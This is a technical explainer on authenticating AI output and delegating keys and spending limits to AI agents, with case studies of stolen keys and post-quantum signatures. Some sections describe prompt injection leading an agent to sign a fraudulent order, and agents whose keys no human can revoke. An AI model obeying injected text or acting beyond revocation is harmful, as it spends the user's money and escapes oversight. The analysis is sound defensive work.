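| Signed receipt (AEX) | Valid if the original request, full response and receipt come with it | Fails | Fails |
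| Answer signed inside a TEE | Valid if everything the key signed comes with it | Fails | Fails |
| Proof of inference | Valid if the prompt, full answer and proof come with it | Fails | Fails |
| Watermark | Survives | Weakened, perhaps undetectable | Mostly or entirely lost |

In practice, the watermark is probably the only evidence of which model wrote the text that survives in the blogger's copy. AEX signs the whole response rather than a paragraph, so a reader checking the signature would need the full response and the traveller's original request, which she may not want to publish. With Sable, the blogger would have to attach a proof of more than 100 MiB.

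The watermark weakens gradually. If the reader's replacement words are favoured only at the ordinary rate of 30%, the paragraph should contain about 45 + 30 = 75 favoured tokens, which is 2.3 standard deviations above the average and just short of the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. Similarly, in SUMMARK's tests, shuffling sentences and deleting words had almost no effect on detection, but bilingual rewriting, which replaces many of the words, cut the average detection rate on mathematics from over 99.9% to 79%, and to 57% in the worst case. A complete translation replaces all the words, so a list of favoured English tokens is of little use for detecting the watermark.

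The watermark's ability to survive edits can also mislead people. If someone changed only "24 hours" to "2 hours", the watermark would be as strong as before. A checker would correctly conclude that the model wrote nearly all of the paragraph, but might then wrongly attribute the new deadline to the model too. A signature would fail verification after the same change, so the reader would at least know that the text had changed.

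### Signed photographs

Signed records can survive editing if every editing program adds to them. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, works this way for photographs, video and other media. A camera or an image generator hashes the picture, adds a statement of where it came from, and signs both with a certified key. When somebody crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program signs a new record that refers to the old one. Guan contrasts C2PA, which records the history of a media file, with AEX, which covers a single exchange with a model.

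To verify the record, a program checks the signer's certificate against a trust list of the certificate authorities that the coalition accepts. Like a browser's list, this list is only as reliable as its least careful authority.

A valid signature can support a false claim, as Nikon found in September 2025. A user discovered that the company's Z6III camera could combine an unsigned image from another source with a new picture in its multiple-exposure mode and sign the result as its own photograph. This didn't require stealing a key or breaking the cryptography. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Honest photographers who had signed their pictures under those certificates also lost evidence they had relied on.

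Many websites and programs strip C2PA records when they process a picture, so a missing record is poor evidence that the picture is fake. A valid record isn't evidence that the scene was real, since a camera will sign a photograph of a screen.

### Models that anyone can run

Companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of some of their models, and anyone can then run them. The developer can sign a hash of the weights so that users can check that they downloaded the genuine file. But the developer never sees the text that other people produce with the model, so only the person or company running it can attest to its output.

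A willing host is better placed to prove which model it ran than the seller of a secret model, because anyone can compute Sable's commitment from the published weights. The startup can therefore check the host's proof without trusting the host or the developer about which model it is. It can check a hash in a TEE report the same way. If the host has retrained the model, even slightly, the hash will differ, and the startup will need someone to explain what the new hash stands for.

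An unwilling user can avoid nearly all of these methods. Somebody running a model at home doesn't have to sign its output, so a missing signature doesn't show that a human wrote the text. They can also leave out a watermark that depends on an add-on or a special way of choosing tokens. Investigators can then rely only on the style of the text. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier told models apart with about 98% accuracy, but it chose among known models, and nobody was trying to disguise the text.

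Even an honest traveller running the agent on her laptop faces the same difficulty. The airline could demand proof that a particular open model chose her flight, but Sable ran on a data-centre GPU with 96 GB of memory and also used up to 175 GiB of system memory. She would have to rent a machine to produce the proof, or move her agent to a host that could produce it for her.

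## Giving keys to AI agents

The traveller's agent needs a way to log in or sign before it can buy a ticket, wherever it runs. She can let it use her own password or key, or give it a separate key and a signed grant that limits what the key can be used for. A guarded service can also check the agent's orders against rules and then sign for it. Or a TEE can hold the agent's key, so even the agent's owner can't extract it.

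### Four arrangements

Sharing a password with an agent takes the least effort, and NIST described it in August 2026 as a common pattern. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives examples that its members reported. AI assistants at private equity firms use partners' logins to open files and email when examining takeover targets, and insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If an agent wrongly refuses a claim, the refusal is logged under the name of an adjuster who may never have seen the claim.

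A shared password also doesn't limit the agent to $400. The traveller can put the limit in her instructions, but *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) points out that she is then relying on the model to behave as expected and resist attacks. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

With a separate key, the agent signs its own orders and attaches the traveller's grant. She can withdraw the grant without changing her password, and the airline can block the agent without blocking her.

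A guarded service keeps the valuable key away from the model. When the agent requests a purchase, ordinary code checks the request against the rules, and the service signs only if the request passes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends a similar design, in which gateways check each request and pass on only limited credentials. If the gateway for a highly capable agent fails, the agent should stop or ask a person instead of continuing unchecked.

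In the fourth arrangement, the TEE creates the key pair and keeps the private key. Unless someone has broken the chip's protection, the owner can't secretly sign an order and blame the agent.

| Arrangement | What the record shows afterward | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's own password or key | The traveller bought a ticket | The traveller, by changing the password or key; the startup, by shutting the agent down |
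| A separate key with a signed grant | This key placed the order under a grant from the traveller | The traveller, by revoking the grant; the startup; the airline, by blocking the key |
| A guarded signing service | The service approved the order; its own log can show who asked and which rule applied | Whoever sets the service's rules; the company that runs it |
| A key in a TEE | Particular software in a TEE placed the order | The traveller, if the key depends on her grant; whoever can switch off the machine |

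### Passing on a $400 limit

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents. In *APEX-Accounting*, a test of accounting work, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, with an average of 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in 12–13% of their runs. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to better results.

A grant names the key that receives the authority and limits the amount, purpose, recipient and time. If the agent passes some of its authority to a subagent, it signs a second grant, which may only narrow the first. Write the first grant as (*a*, *P*, *R*, *t*), for the largest amount, the permitted purposes, the permitted recipients and the expiry time. A later grant (*a*′, *P*′, *R*′, *t*′) is acceptable only if

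*a*′ ≤ *a*, *P*′ ⊆ *P*, *R*′ ⊆ *R* and *t*′ ≤ *t*,

where ⊆ means that the new grant permits nothing that the old one didn't.

Suppose the traveller wants to fly to Lisbon. The agent adds the startup's ban on non-refundable tickets before passing the job on.

| Step | Amount | Purpose | Recipient | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's grant to the agent | Up to $400 | One ticket to Lisbon | Any of three named airlines | Until Friday noon |
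| Agent's grant to a subagent | Up to $400 | One refundable ticket to Lisbon | This airline | Until Thursday noon |
| Subagent's order | $390 | One refundable ticket to Lisbon | This airline | Thursday, 11:40 |

The subagent sends the airline both grants with its order. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, the verifier works backward from the last link to the first. The airline could do the same:

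1. The subagent's key signed the order, and the order fits the second grant.
2. The agent's key signed the second grant, which names the subagent's key and is no wider than the first.
3. The traveller's key signed the first grant, which names the agent's key.
4. Nobody has revoked either grant, and the airline knows whose key the traveller's is, perhaps from a state credential.

If the subagent changes $400 to $900 in its own grant, the agent's signature on it no longer verifies. If the subagent writes a new $900 grant for a helper, the subagent's own signature verifies, but the airline refuses the grant because the amount rises from one link to the next. *AGENTCAP* also caps the length of a chain and checks each link for revocation every time, because a link can be revoked at any moment.

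Amounts and dates are easy to compare, but purposes are harder. One company's "leisure travel" may or may not include another's "flight booking", and Otsuka and colleagues note that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing them. The initial permissions can also be wrong. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some systems let a model choose these permissions and then use cryptography to prevent anyone from widening them. If the model chooses permissions that are too broad, the cryptography will still enforce them.

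The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that withdrawing a grant also cancel all the grants below it. This rule needs care when two people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a design in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission remains valid.

### Two subagents with $400 each

Narrowing each grant doesn't limit the total spent. Suppose the agent starts two subagents and gives each a $400 grant for a different airline. One buys a $390 ticket and the other a $380 ticket. Each airline checks its own chain and finds nothing wrong, because its ticket is under $400 and it can't see the other order. But the traveller has spent $770, when she wanted to spend at most $400 in total.

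*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. One remedy is to divide the money in advance. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, subtracts a subagent's allowance from its parent's, so they can't both spend it. (An earlier version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with $400 could give a subagent −$100 and end up with $500.) The drawback of dividing the money is that if two subagents have $200 each, neither can buy a $390 ticket, even though their combined $400 would cover it.

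For a single ticket, it makes more sense to let both subagents search and have one ledger approve every purchase. The startup could keep the ledger, or the traveller's card company could if both payments pass through it. The ledger must also handle payments whose outcome is still unknown. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains what can go wrong. In the airline case, the first subagent sends a $390 payment and the reply gets lost. The agent assumes the payment failed and lets the second subagent spend $380. Then the first payment goes through after all.

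Their solution is to keep the $390 reserved until there is reliable evidence that the payment succeeded or failed. The ledger accepts a new order of *x* dollars only if

spent + reserved + *x* ≤ 400.

The traveller may miss a cheap fare while the ledger waits, but she won't pay for two tickets. Zhu and Wang also show that subagents can't all safely keep spending from a shared pool after they lose contact with each other. While cut off, each can safely spend only money that was set aside for it alone before contact was lost.

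The paper tests the protocol with formal models and deliberate crashes, not in live use. Overspending is a real problem, though, and the paper cites earlier work that documented 63 budget overruns in production systems. It also points out that AIP, one of the signed-chain designs, passes a dollar ceiling down the chain but relies on the surrounding software to track the running total.

### Three tokens from South and colleagues

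The proposal by South and colleagues extends OpenID Connect, the protocol behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". It uses three signed tokens. The first is the traveller's usual ID token, issued by her login provider. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The traveller signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two (by their hashes, for example) and states what the agent may do and until when.

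An airline that trusts the login provider can check all three and learn that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person allowed. This requires few new institutions because people already have accounts with login providers. However, it makes everyone depend on a central provider, and South and colleagues offer verifiable credentials as an alternative.

Few people would write a formal permission themselves. Under the proposal, the traveller could write "buy one refundable ticket to Lisbon for under $400", and a model would turn this into precise rules. She would check the rules before ordinary software enforced them. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too ambiguous to enforce on their own, and leave testing the translation step to later work.

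### OAuth across several companies

OAuth token exchange gets a similar result through servers. The agent sends its own credential and the traveller's token to an authorization server, and receives a new token that names her and the agent in separate fields. A subagent can make another exchange to get a narrower token.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) warns that recording a chain of delegation doesn't by itself narrow the authority at each step. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write that the current standard treats the record of earlier parties in a chain as informational only and doesn't define how to validate the path. They propose a remedy, as do Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*. Both proposals are drafts.

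*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request can pass from one company's systems to another's. The startup's server signs a statement addressed to the airline's server, which checks it and issues a token that works on the airline's own systems. These steps repeat each time the request passes to another company. By August 2026 the specification was in the queue for publication as a proposed IETF standard. The IETF reports many implementations, including one in Keycloak, an open-source login server.

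The airline must already trust the startup's server, and it relies on that server to report what the traveller wanted. Servers may add, remove or change the details they pass along, and the specification doesn't define a format for those details. With the signed chain, the airline could instead read the traveller's $400 limit and check her signature on it.

Transaction tokens protect an order as it moves between programs inside one organization. Once the order reaches the airline, its systems might pass it from a booking program to a payment program and then to a ticketing program. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token that lasts minutes or less and fixes the customer, the purpose and details such as the price. If a hacked program inside the airline changes the price, the others can detect it. The token is valid only inside the organization it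 was made for. Two other proposals are not yet standards. *Cross-domain Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Ni, 2026) would let other organizations accept the token, and *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would name both the agent and its principal in it.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is built for purchases. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes an open mandate, which states what the traveller would accept, from a closed mandate, which approves one particular purchase.

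She first sees her limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, and signs open mandates for the purchase and the payment, which include the agent's public key. When the agent finds a flight, the airline signs a description of the order, and the agent signs closed mandates tied to the order's hash. The airline checks that the order fits her purchase mandate, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate. If she is at her screen when the agent finds a flight, she can sign the closed mandates herself.

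PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that in April Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. A purchase made through the protocol involves several companies, but the current version does not cover one shopping agent delegating to another.

OAuth chaining is the most finished of these designs for several hops between organizations, and it suits companies that have already arranged to trust each other. Signed chains such as *AGENTCAP*'s would let the airline verify each hop directly, but they lack a common standard. Neither fits the traveller's laptop agent well, because the airline has no prior arrangement with her laptop and may not understand its grants.

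### Valid signatures on bad orders

Suppose the agent reads a web page about Lisbon that contains hidden instructions to book through a fake airline run by a fraudster. The agent follows them and signs a $390 order. The signature is valid and the amount is within the limit, so the fraudster doesn't need to steal the key. The next section covers key theft.

Surapani and colleagues treat such attacks as a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with authority uses it for someone who has none. Here, text from a web page gets the agent to use the traveller's authority. Honest mistakes look the same in the record. If the agent confuses 3 May with 5 March, its signature is just as valid, even if the key is kept in a TEE.

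Strict limits can stop some of these orders and cap the losses from the rest. The traveller's grant names three airlines, so a guarded service or her card company could refuse to pay the fraudster. A limit on the number of uses also helps, because a key that allows only *k* orders of up to $400 each limits the total loss to $400 × *k*. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends limits on use because they work even when a revocation arrives late.

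Limits on single actions can miss harmful combinations. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent allowed to read documents and send email. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let a hijacker send confidential files to an outsider. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

Asking the traveller to approve the final order would let her catch the wrong date, if she read it. NIST compares frequent approval requests to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until they tap "approve" to make them stop. The comparison is plausible, though NIST doesn't measure how often people approve agents' requests blindly. It also warns that an agent that can ask its user questions may ask for her password. It mentions an alternative in which people approve a "flight plan" for the whole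 task. The traveller might then see another request only if the agent tries something unusual, such as booking with a new airline.

Under AP2, the airline and the payment processor return signed receipts after the purchase, and these can be matched with the mandates in a dispute. If the agent spent $900, together they show that somebody failed to enforce her limit. If it bought a $390 ticket for the wrong day and her mandate gave no dates, they show that she authorized the purchase, which may weaken her case.

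Making actions reversible also helps. The airline could hold the seat for a day before charging her card, to give her time to notice the wrong date. But Zhu and Wang note that when an action's effect is permanent, undoing it is a weaker protection than preventing it. The airline could refund her fare, but it could not undo the disclosure of her passport number to a stranger.

### Copied agents

If the startup copies a running agent along with its key, the airline can't tell the two copies apart. A nonce doesn't help, because both copies can sign it. When one of them misbehaves, the record shows only that a holder of that key did it.

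Copies can also break rules that depend on an agent's memory. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, so that the agent can't approve several purchases under the same permission. A copy without a record of the other's actions could present the same mandate to a second airline. Neither airline would notice the duplicate, though the traveller's payment provider might.

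The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a separate identity for each running instance, but allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one. A TEE can help keep instances separate if the software never exports its key, because each copy then has to create its own key and obtain a new grant.

Separate keys don't prevent two copies from each spending $400, so the ledger is still needed. Zhu and Wang's protocol gives each operation a fixed number, and the payment gateway charges only once if a retry repeats that number. The protocol also numbers successive holders of a budget and rejects orders from earlier holders, which can block an old copy that resumes after its replacement has taken over. Two copies with the same key and the same current holder number remain indistinguishable.

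### Keys that no human can revoke

A key may be revocable even if its owner can't extract it. If the TEE key works only with the traveller's grant, she can withdraw the grant and the airline will refuse the next order. But if the key directly controls money, as with a cryptocurrency account where any valid signature can authorize a payment, no issuer can cancel it, and switching off the machine could leave the money stuck.

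Such a key can make an agent's promises more credible. Two traders who don't trust each other might leave $10,000 with an escrow agent, which will pay the seller when the goods arrive. If the buyer could revoke the agent's key, he could take delivery and then block the payment. South describes a related idea, "sovereign" agent identity, in which each agent manages its own keys. He expects it to allow a more open and decentralized system, since agents could deal with each other directly.

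But the same paper argues that a secure system needs a quick way to remove a rogue agent everywhere. An agent can act at machine speed and pass its authority to others, so a hijacked one can do a lot of damage before anyone understands what has happened. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise requires organizations to revoke an agent's identity and erase its keys when they retire it. Hardware flaws are another reason to make keys revocable. Researchers have already extracted signing keys from programs inside TEEs, and a thief could use an irrevocable key for as long as the account had money.

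The escrow agent only needs a key that neither trader can revoke alone. The account could let any two of the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator freeze the money, or return it to the buyer if the agent fails to act within 30 days. The arbitrator might collude with one side or come under government pressure, but these risks seem easier to manage than a visibly malfunctioning agent that nobody can stop. If only a few dollars are at stake, the traders might reasonably accept an irrevocable key.

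Even ordinary grants can be hard to revoke. South calls this a largely unsolved problem for chains that agents extend without contacting the original issuer. After the traveller cancels the first grant, a subagent three steps away may still present its copy to an airline that hasn't checked for cancellations. But if her grant expires on Friday, the airline will refuse it after that without having to hear from her.

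## Stolen keys and recovery

An expiry date also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. If somebody copies the subagent's key on Thursday morning, its grant covers only one refundable ticket to Lisbon and expires at noon. A thief who steals the key of the issuer that certified the traveller isn't limited in this way, because they can use it to create credentials for new travellers.

### What each key is worth to a thief

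| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | Who is likely to notice | Who can revoke it | How fast relying parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's key | Orders from that agent, within its grant | The traveller, from her card statement | The traveller or the startup; the airline can block the key for itself | At their next revocation check, or when the credential expires |
| An operator's key | Any number of false agents in the startup's name | The startup, if it compares orders with its own records | The startup, or the issuer that certified it | In minutes if they fetch the startup's keys afresh; later if they use stored copies |
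| An issuer's key | Credentials for anyone the issuer may vouch for | A victim, or somebody watching a transparency log | The issuer, or whoever keeps the list of trusted issuers | Within about three days for browsers in the eMudhra case; later for software with its own list |
| A manufacturer's key | Hardware reports for any software, even from chips that don't exist | Possibly nobody, since a false report looks genuine | The manufacturer; relying parties can refuse its chips | When they next update their lists |

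Revocation also causes more disruption toward the bottom of the table. Blocking one agent's key inconveniences one traveller, but withdrawing an issuer cuts off everyone it certified honestly, so the people in charge have reason to hesitate.

Some systems don't fit these levels neatly. In the PGP web of trust, every introducer acts as a small issuer. A thief with Ana's key can vouch for false keys, but only to people who rated Ana, and nobody has a list of those people to warn. A DID with two keys combines two levels in one identity. The operational key on the laptop is an agent's key, while the administrative key works like an issuer's key for that identity alone.

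### A Microsoft signing key from 2016

In 2023, intruders used an issuer's stolen signing key to read US officials' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes how Storm-0558, a group it links to China, forged access tokens. An access token is a signed string that a login service issues after someone signs in and that an email server accepts as proof of that sign-in. Anyone with the signing key can make a token for any user without signing in.

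Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for personal accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced such keys by hand, and after a major outage linked to that process in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them. It had no alarm for keys that were too old.

The key should also have been useless against companies and governments, whose accounts used separate keys. But Microsoft had begun listing both sets of keys in one place at customers' request, and its email software didn't check which set a key came from. The stolen key therefore opened almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

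The intruders got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and into 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft first publicly estimated about 25 organizations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first, on 15 June 2023, because it paid extra for a log of mailbox access and had written its own alert for that log. For ten days, Microsoft assumed that the intruders had infected computers or stolen ordinary credentials. On 26 June it realized that they were signing tokens with the 2016 key. They had been reading mail since at least 15 May. Microsoft normally kept these logs for only 30 days, so the intruders may have started earlier.

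The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft give different dates for the repair. The Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, two days before the company recognized the key's role. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) gives more believable dates. According to that account, Microsoft blocked tokens signed with the key in its webmail service on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked the remaining tokens for personal accounts on 3 July.

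Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, including a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. In September 2023 it named a probable cause, a file of memory contents saved when a signing system crashed. It never found such a file containing the key, and it corrected its account only in March 2024. When the inquiry ended, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the thieves had obtained the key, or whether they had taken others.

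Because a central issuer handled the repair, customers didn't have to do anything, but warning them was harder. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and some mistook its messages for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link, and learned from the FBI a month later that intruders had read his mail.

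### 1.5 million tokens at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and its founder said that AI had written all of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how Wiz found the agents' credentials within minutes of browsing the site. The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its database. Exposing the key is normal with this type of database, provided the owner also sets rules for which rows it can access. Moltbook had set none, so any visitor could read and change everything in the database.

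The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained working credentials for other companies' services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. An outsider with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. About 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of roughly 88 each. The tokens had never proved that an AI was behind an account, because people could post through the same interface.

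Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026. Moltbook secured the first tables at 23:29 and the last at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. During that time, Wiz found that it could still edit posts even though Moltbook had blocked access to the tokens. This may have been more dangerous than the exposed tokens, because an attacker could have planted text in a popular post to hijack agents whose tokens had not been stolen.

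Closing the tables didn't cancel tokens that someone had already copied. Wiz deleted its copies, but another researcher had independently found the same hole, and attackers could have found it too. Restoring security required replacing every exposed token and every OpenAI key in the messages.

A stolen token normally affects one agent. This loss was so large because Moltbook stored every agent's secret in one place. If each agent had kept a private key and Moltbook had stored only the public keys, someone reading the database couldn't have signed anything, though someone who could also change it could have substituted their own public keys. Services that use tokens can get similar protection from Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a standard that NIST recommends. The agent signs each request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

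### Short lifetimes and rotation

If a thief copies a credential at a uniformly random moment in its lifetime *L*, the credential has an average of *L*/2 left before it expires. That average is 30 minutes for a one-hour credential and 45 days for a 90-day credential, which is 2,160 times as long.

This assumes that the thief can't renew the credential, which is usually true if they have copied only a file. A thief who controls the startup's server may be able to renew it, because the service that renews SPIFFE certificates will detect the right program running under the right account and issue another certificate.

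The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the theft. If the owner notices after a time *D* that is shorter than *L*, and every relying party learns of the revocation at once, the thief has on average

*D* − *D*²/(2*L*).

With a 90-day credential and a theft noticed after one day, that is 23 hours and 52 minutes. Protecting long-lived credentials therefore depends mostly on fast detection, while a short lifetime limits the damage even if nobody detects the theft. In 30 minutes, an agent placing a thousand orders a minute can still place 30,000, so the startup also needs spending limits.

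Short-lived tokens alone wouldn't have stopped Storm-0558, because it could sign new ones with the stolen key. When an issuer's signing key is stolen, the key's own lifetime limits how long the thief can forge tokens. To rotate the key, the issuer creates a new one, publishes its public half, starts signing with the new key, and stops accepting the old key once the last legitimate tokens signed with it have expired. Microsoft had not stopped accepting the old key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends frequent automatic rotation, for example every month.

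Rotation has drawbacks. If the startup runs ten thousand copies of its agent with one-hour certificates, it needs at least 240,000 certificates a day, and an outage at the issuing service can disable every copy within an hour. Outages like Microsoft's are one reason companies put rotation off. Automating rotation makes mistakes less likely, but the company has to monitor the program, because if it fails silently, the old key stays in use.

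### Hardware, split keys and records of issue

If a key is in a hardware security module, a thief who breaks into the server can request signatures, as the DigiNotar intruder did, but loses access to the key when the owner regains control. However, researchers have extracted keys from some processors that were supposed to protect them. The owner also needs a backup of the key in case the module breaks, which gives a thief a second target. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that traditional modules may not handle the volume of signatures at the largest companies, but it recommends that those companies isolate their keys too.

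Another defence is to divide a key among several holders. In a threshold signature scheme, each of *n* holders has a share, and any *t* of them can together produce one ordinary signature without assembling the whole key. A higher *t* gives more protection against theft but less against lost shares. Suppose each of three shares independently has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being lost each year (both figures are invented).

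| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief can sign | Yearly chance that the owner can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary key | 1% | 1% |
| Any two of three shares | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three shares | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring two of three key holders to sign looks best here, but the benefit shrinks if all the holders run the same flawed software. The holders must also be online when someone needs a signature. They must check what they sign, because if they approve every request, the scheme protects against the theft of a share but not against a false request.

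Transparency logs help people discover misuse of an issuer's key. For access tokens, the Cyber Safety Review Board goes further and recommends that the issuer record every token it creates and that its services refuse any token missing from the record. Google's identity system relies on this method as much as possible. The method would have blocked the forged tokens despite their valid signatures, because Microsoft had never issued them.

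But each check requires a lookup in the issuer's database, and the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on the issuer's logins. For those services, the issuer can limit the damage from a stolen key by using a separate signing key for each customer, though it then has to manage far more keys. Some cloud companies also hide private data in their tokens so that a forgery without it triggers an alert, but a careful forger could notice the data and copy it.

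### Getting an identity back

Suppose the traveller loses the phone that holds her keys. If a government issued her credential, she can prove who she is with her identity card, and the issuer will revoke the old credential and give her a new one. Her name stays in the register, and only the key changes. But an impostor with a convincing forged card can ask for the same help, so the recovery procedure is another way to steal an identity. A thief will try it if it is easier than stealing the phone.

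If her identity is instead a DID on a blockchain, and the phone held its only administrative key, no official can hand the DID to an impostor or restore it to her. Credentials that name the old DID become useless to her, and an agent registered under it loses its ratings. A thief who has the key can replace it and lock her out, and nothing on the blockchain shows which of them is the rightful owner.

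The owner of an identifier can reduce the risk from a stolen key by preparing a second key in advance. When she creates the identifier, she generates two key pairs. She publishes the first public key but only a hash of the second. The registry accepts a change of keys only if the second key signs it, and each change must include the hash of another key. A thief who copies the first key from her laptop can sign orders but can't take over the identifier. KERI, a system for self-managed identifiers, calls this method pre-rotation. The method works only if she can keep an unused key safe for years and still find it when she needs it.

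The did:plc method used by Bluesky handles recovery by ranking keys. For 72 hours after a change, a higher-ranked key can undo what a lower-ranked one did. This helps an owner who notices a theft quickly, but a thief with the highest-ranked key can use the same rule to undo the owner's changes.

A key's owner could also let any two of three friends replace her key. She would then rely on them as she would on a recovery office, and someone might trick or bribe two of them. A waiting period would give her time to object to a false request. But if the old key is all anyone needs to object, a thief who has it can also block her genuine request.

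An agent's key rarely needs this much care, because if the traveller still controls her own identity, she can give the agent a new key and sign a new grant within minutes. It makes sense to spend most of the effort on recovering the principal's identity and to treat agents' keys as disposable. Agents with their own followers or ratings are an exception, because a new identity would start without them.

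### When the signature algorithm fails

All of these defences assume that an attacker can't work out a private key from the public one. If that stops being true for an algorithm, the attacker doesn't have to steal the private key, because certificates and DID documents publish the public one. Hardware storage and split signing don't help, and neither does monthly rotation if the new key uses the same algorithm. Even a signed revocation could be forged. The eMudhra case was a small example that involved only one company's keys, whereas a failure of the algorithm would affect every authority, registry and chip that used it.

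On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and didn't disclose whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both. They reported the findings to the US government and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

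*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Those two families include most signature algorithms now used on the web. Prince's advice is a sensible basis for planning, but the joint statement doesn't confirm it. The statement also doesn't mention Chrome's plan to stop trusting certificate authority keys that use ECDSA P-256, so that plan is weak evidence about which algorithm the companies studied.

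On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. It also asked them to make algorithms easy to replace, ahead of a 1 January deadline in its own migration programme (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

The new algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), considers this an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is still choosing replacements for current algorithms. People would have more reason to trust the candidates that survive such attacks, unless AI breaks them all.

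### Post-quantum signatures in certificates, DIDs and chips

The replacements need more space. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) compares the main options. The first row of the table adds a common current algorithm.

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | In use today |
| ML-DSA | 1,312–2,592 | 2,420–4,627 | Certificates and internet protocols |
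| FN-DSA | 897–1,793 | 666–1,280 | Small devices |
| SLH-DSA | 32–64 | 7,856–49,856 | Firmware and certificate authorities |
| LMS and XMSS | 32–64 | 2,500–12,000 | Firmware and secure startup |

ML-DSA and FN-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers have studied these problems less than the hash functions behind the other three schemes. NIST had not yet published the FN-DSA standard when D'Onghia and Lioy wrote in January 2026.

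When a browser connects to the startup's website, it receives two public keys and checks three signatures. Together these take 320 bytes with ECDSA P-256 and 9,884 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA, not counting the transparency logs' timestamps. The traveller's two grants and the subagent's order also contain three signatures and two new keys, so they would grow by the same amount. An extra ten kilobytes or so hardly matters for one ticket, but it adds up for a website with millions of visitors.

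The IETF has defined how to put ML-DSA keys into X.509 certificates. For the web, Google and Cloudflare began testing a more compact format in 2025, Merkle Tree Certificates, in which an authority signs certificates in large batches. If the browser already has the batch's root hash, a site in a batch of a million can prove its membership with 20 hashes (640 bytes) instead of sending a chain of large signatures.

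DIDs can in principle adopt new algorithms easily, since a DID document can list keys of different types. The method behind the identifier may be harder to change. A did:web identifier is only as safe as the web certificates it depends on. On Ethereum, ordinary accounts authorize changes with elliptic-curve signatures, so an attacker who could forge those signatures could take over an identifier regardless of the keys listed in its document. A did:key identifier is an encoding of the public key, so a new key means a new identity.

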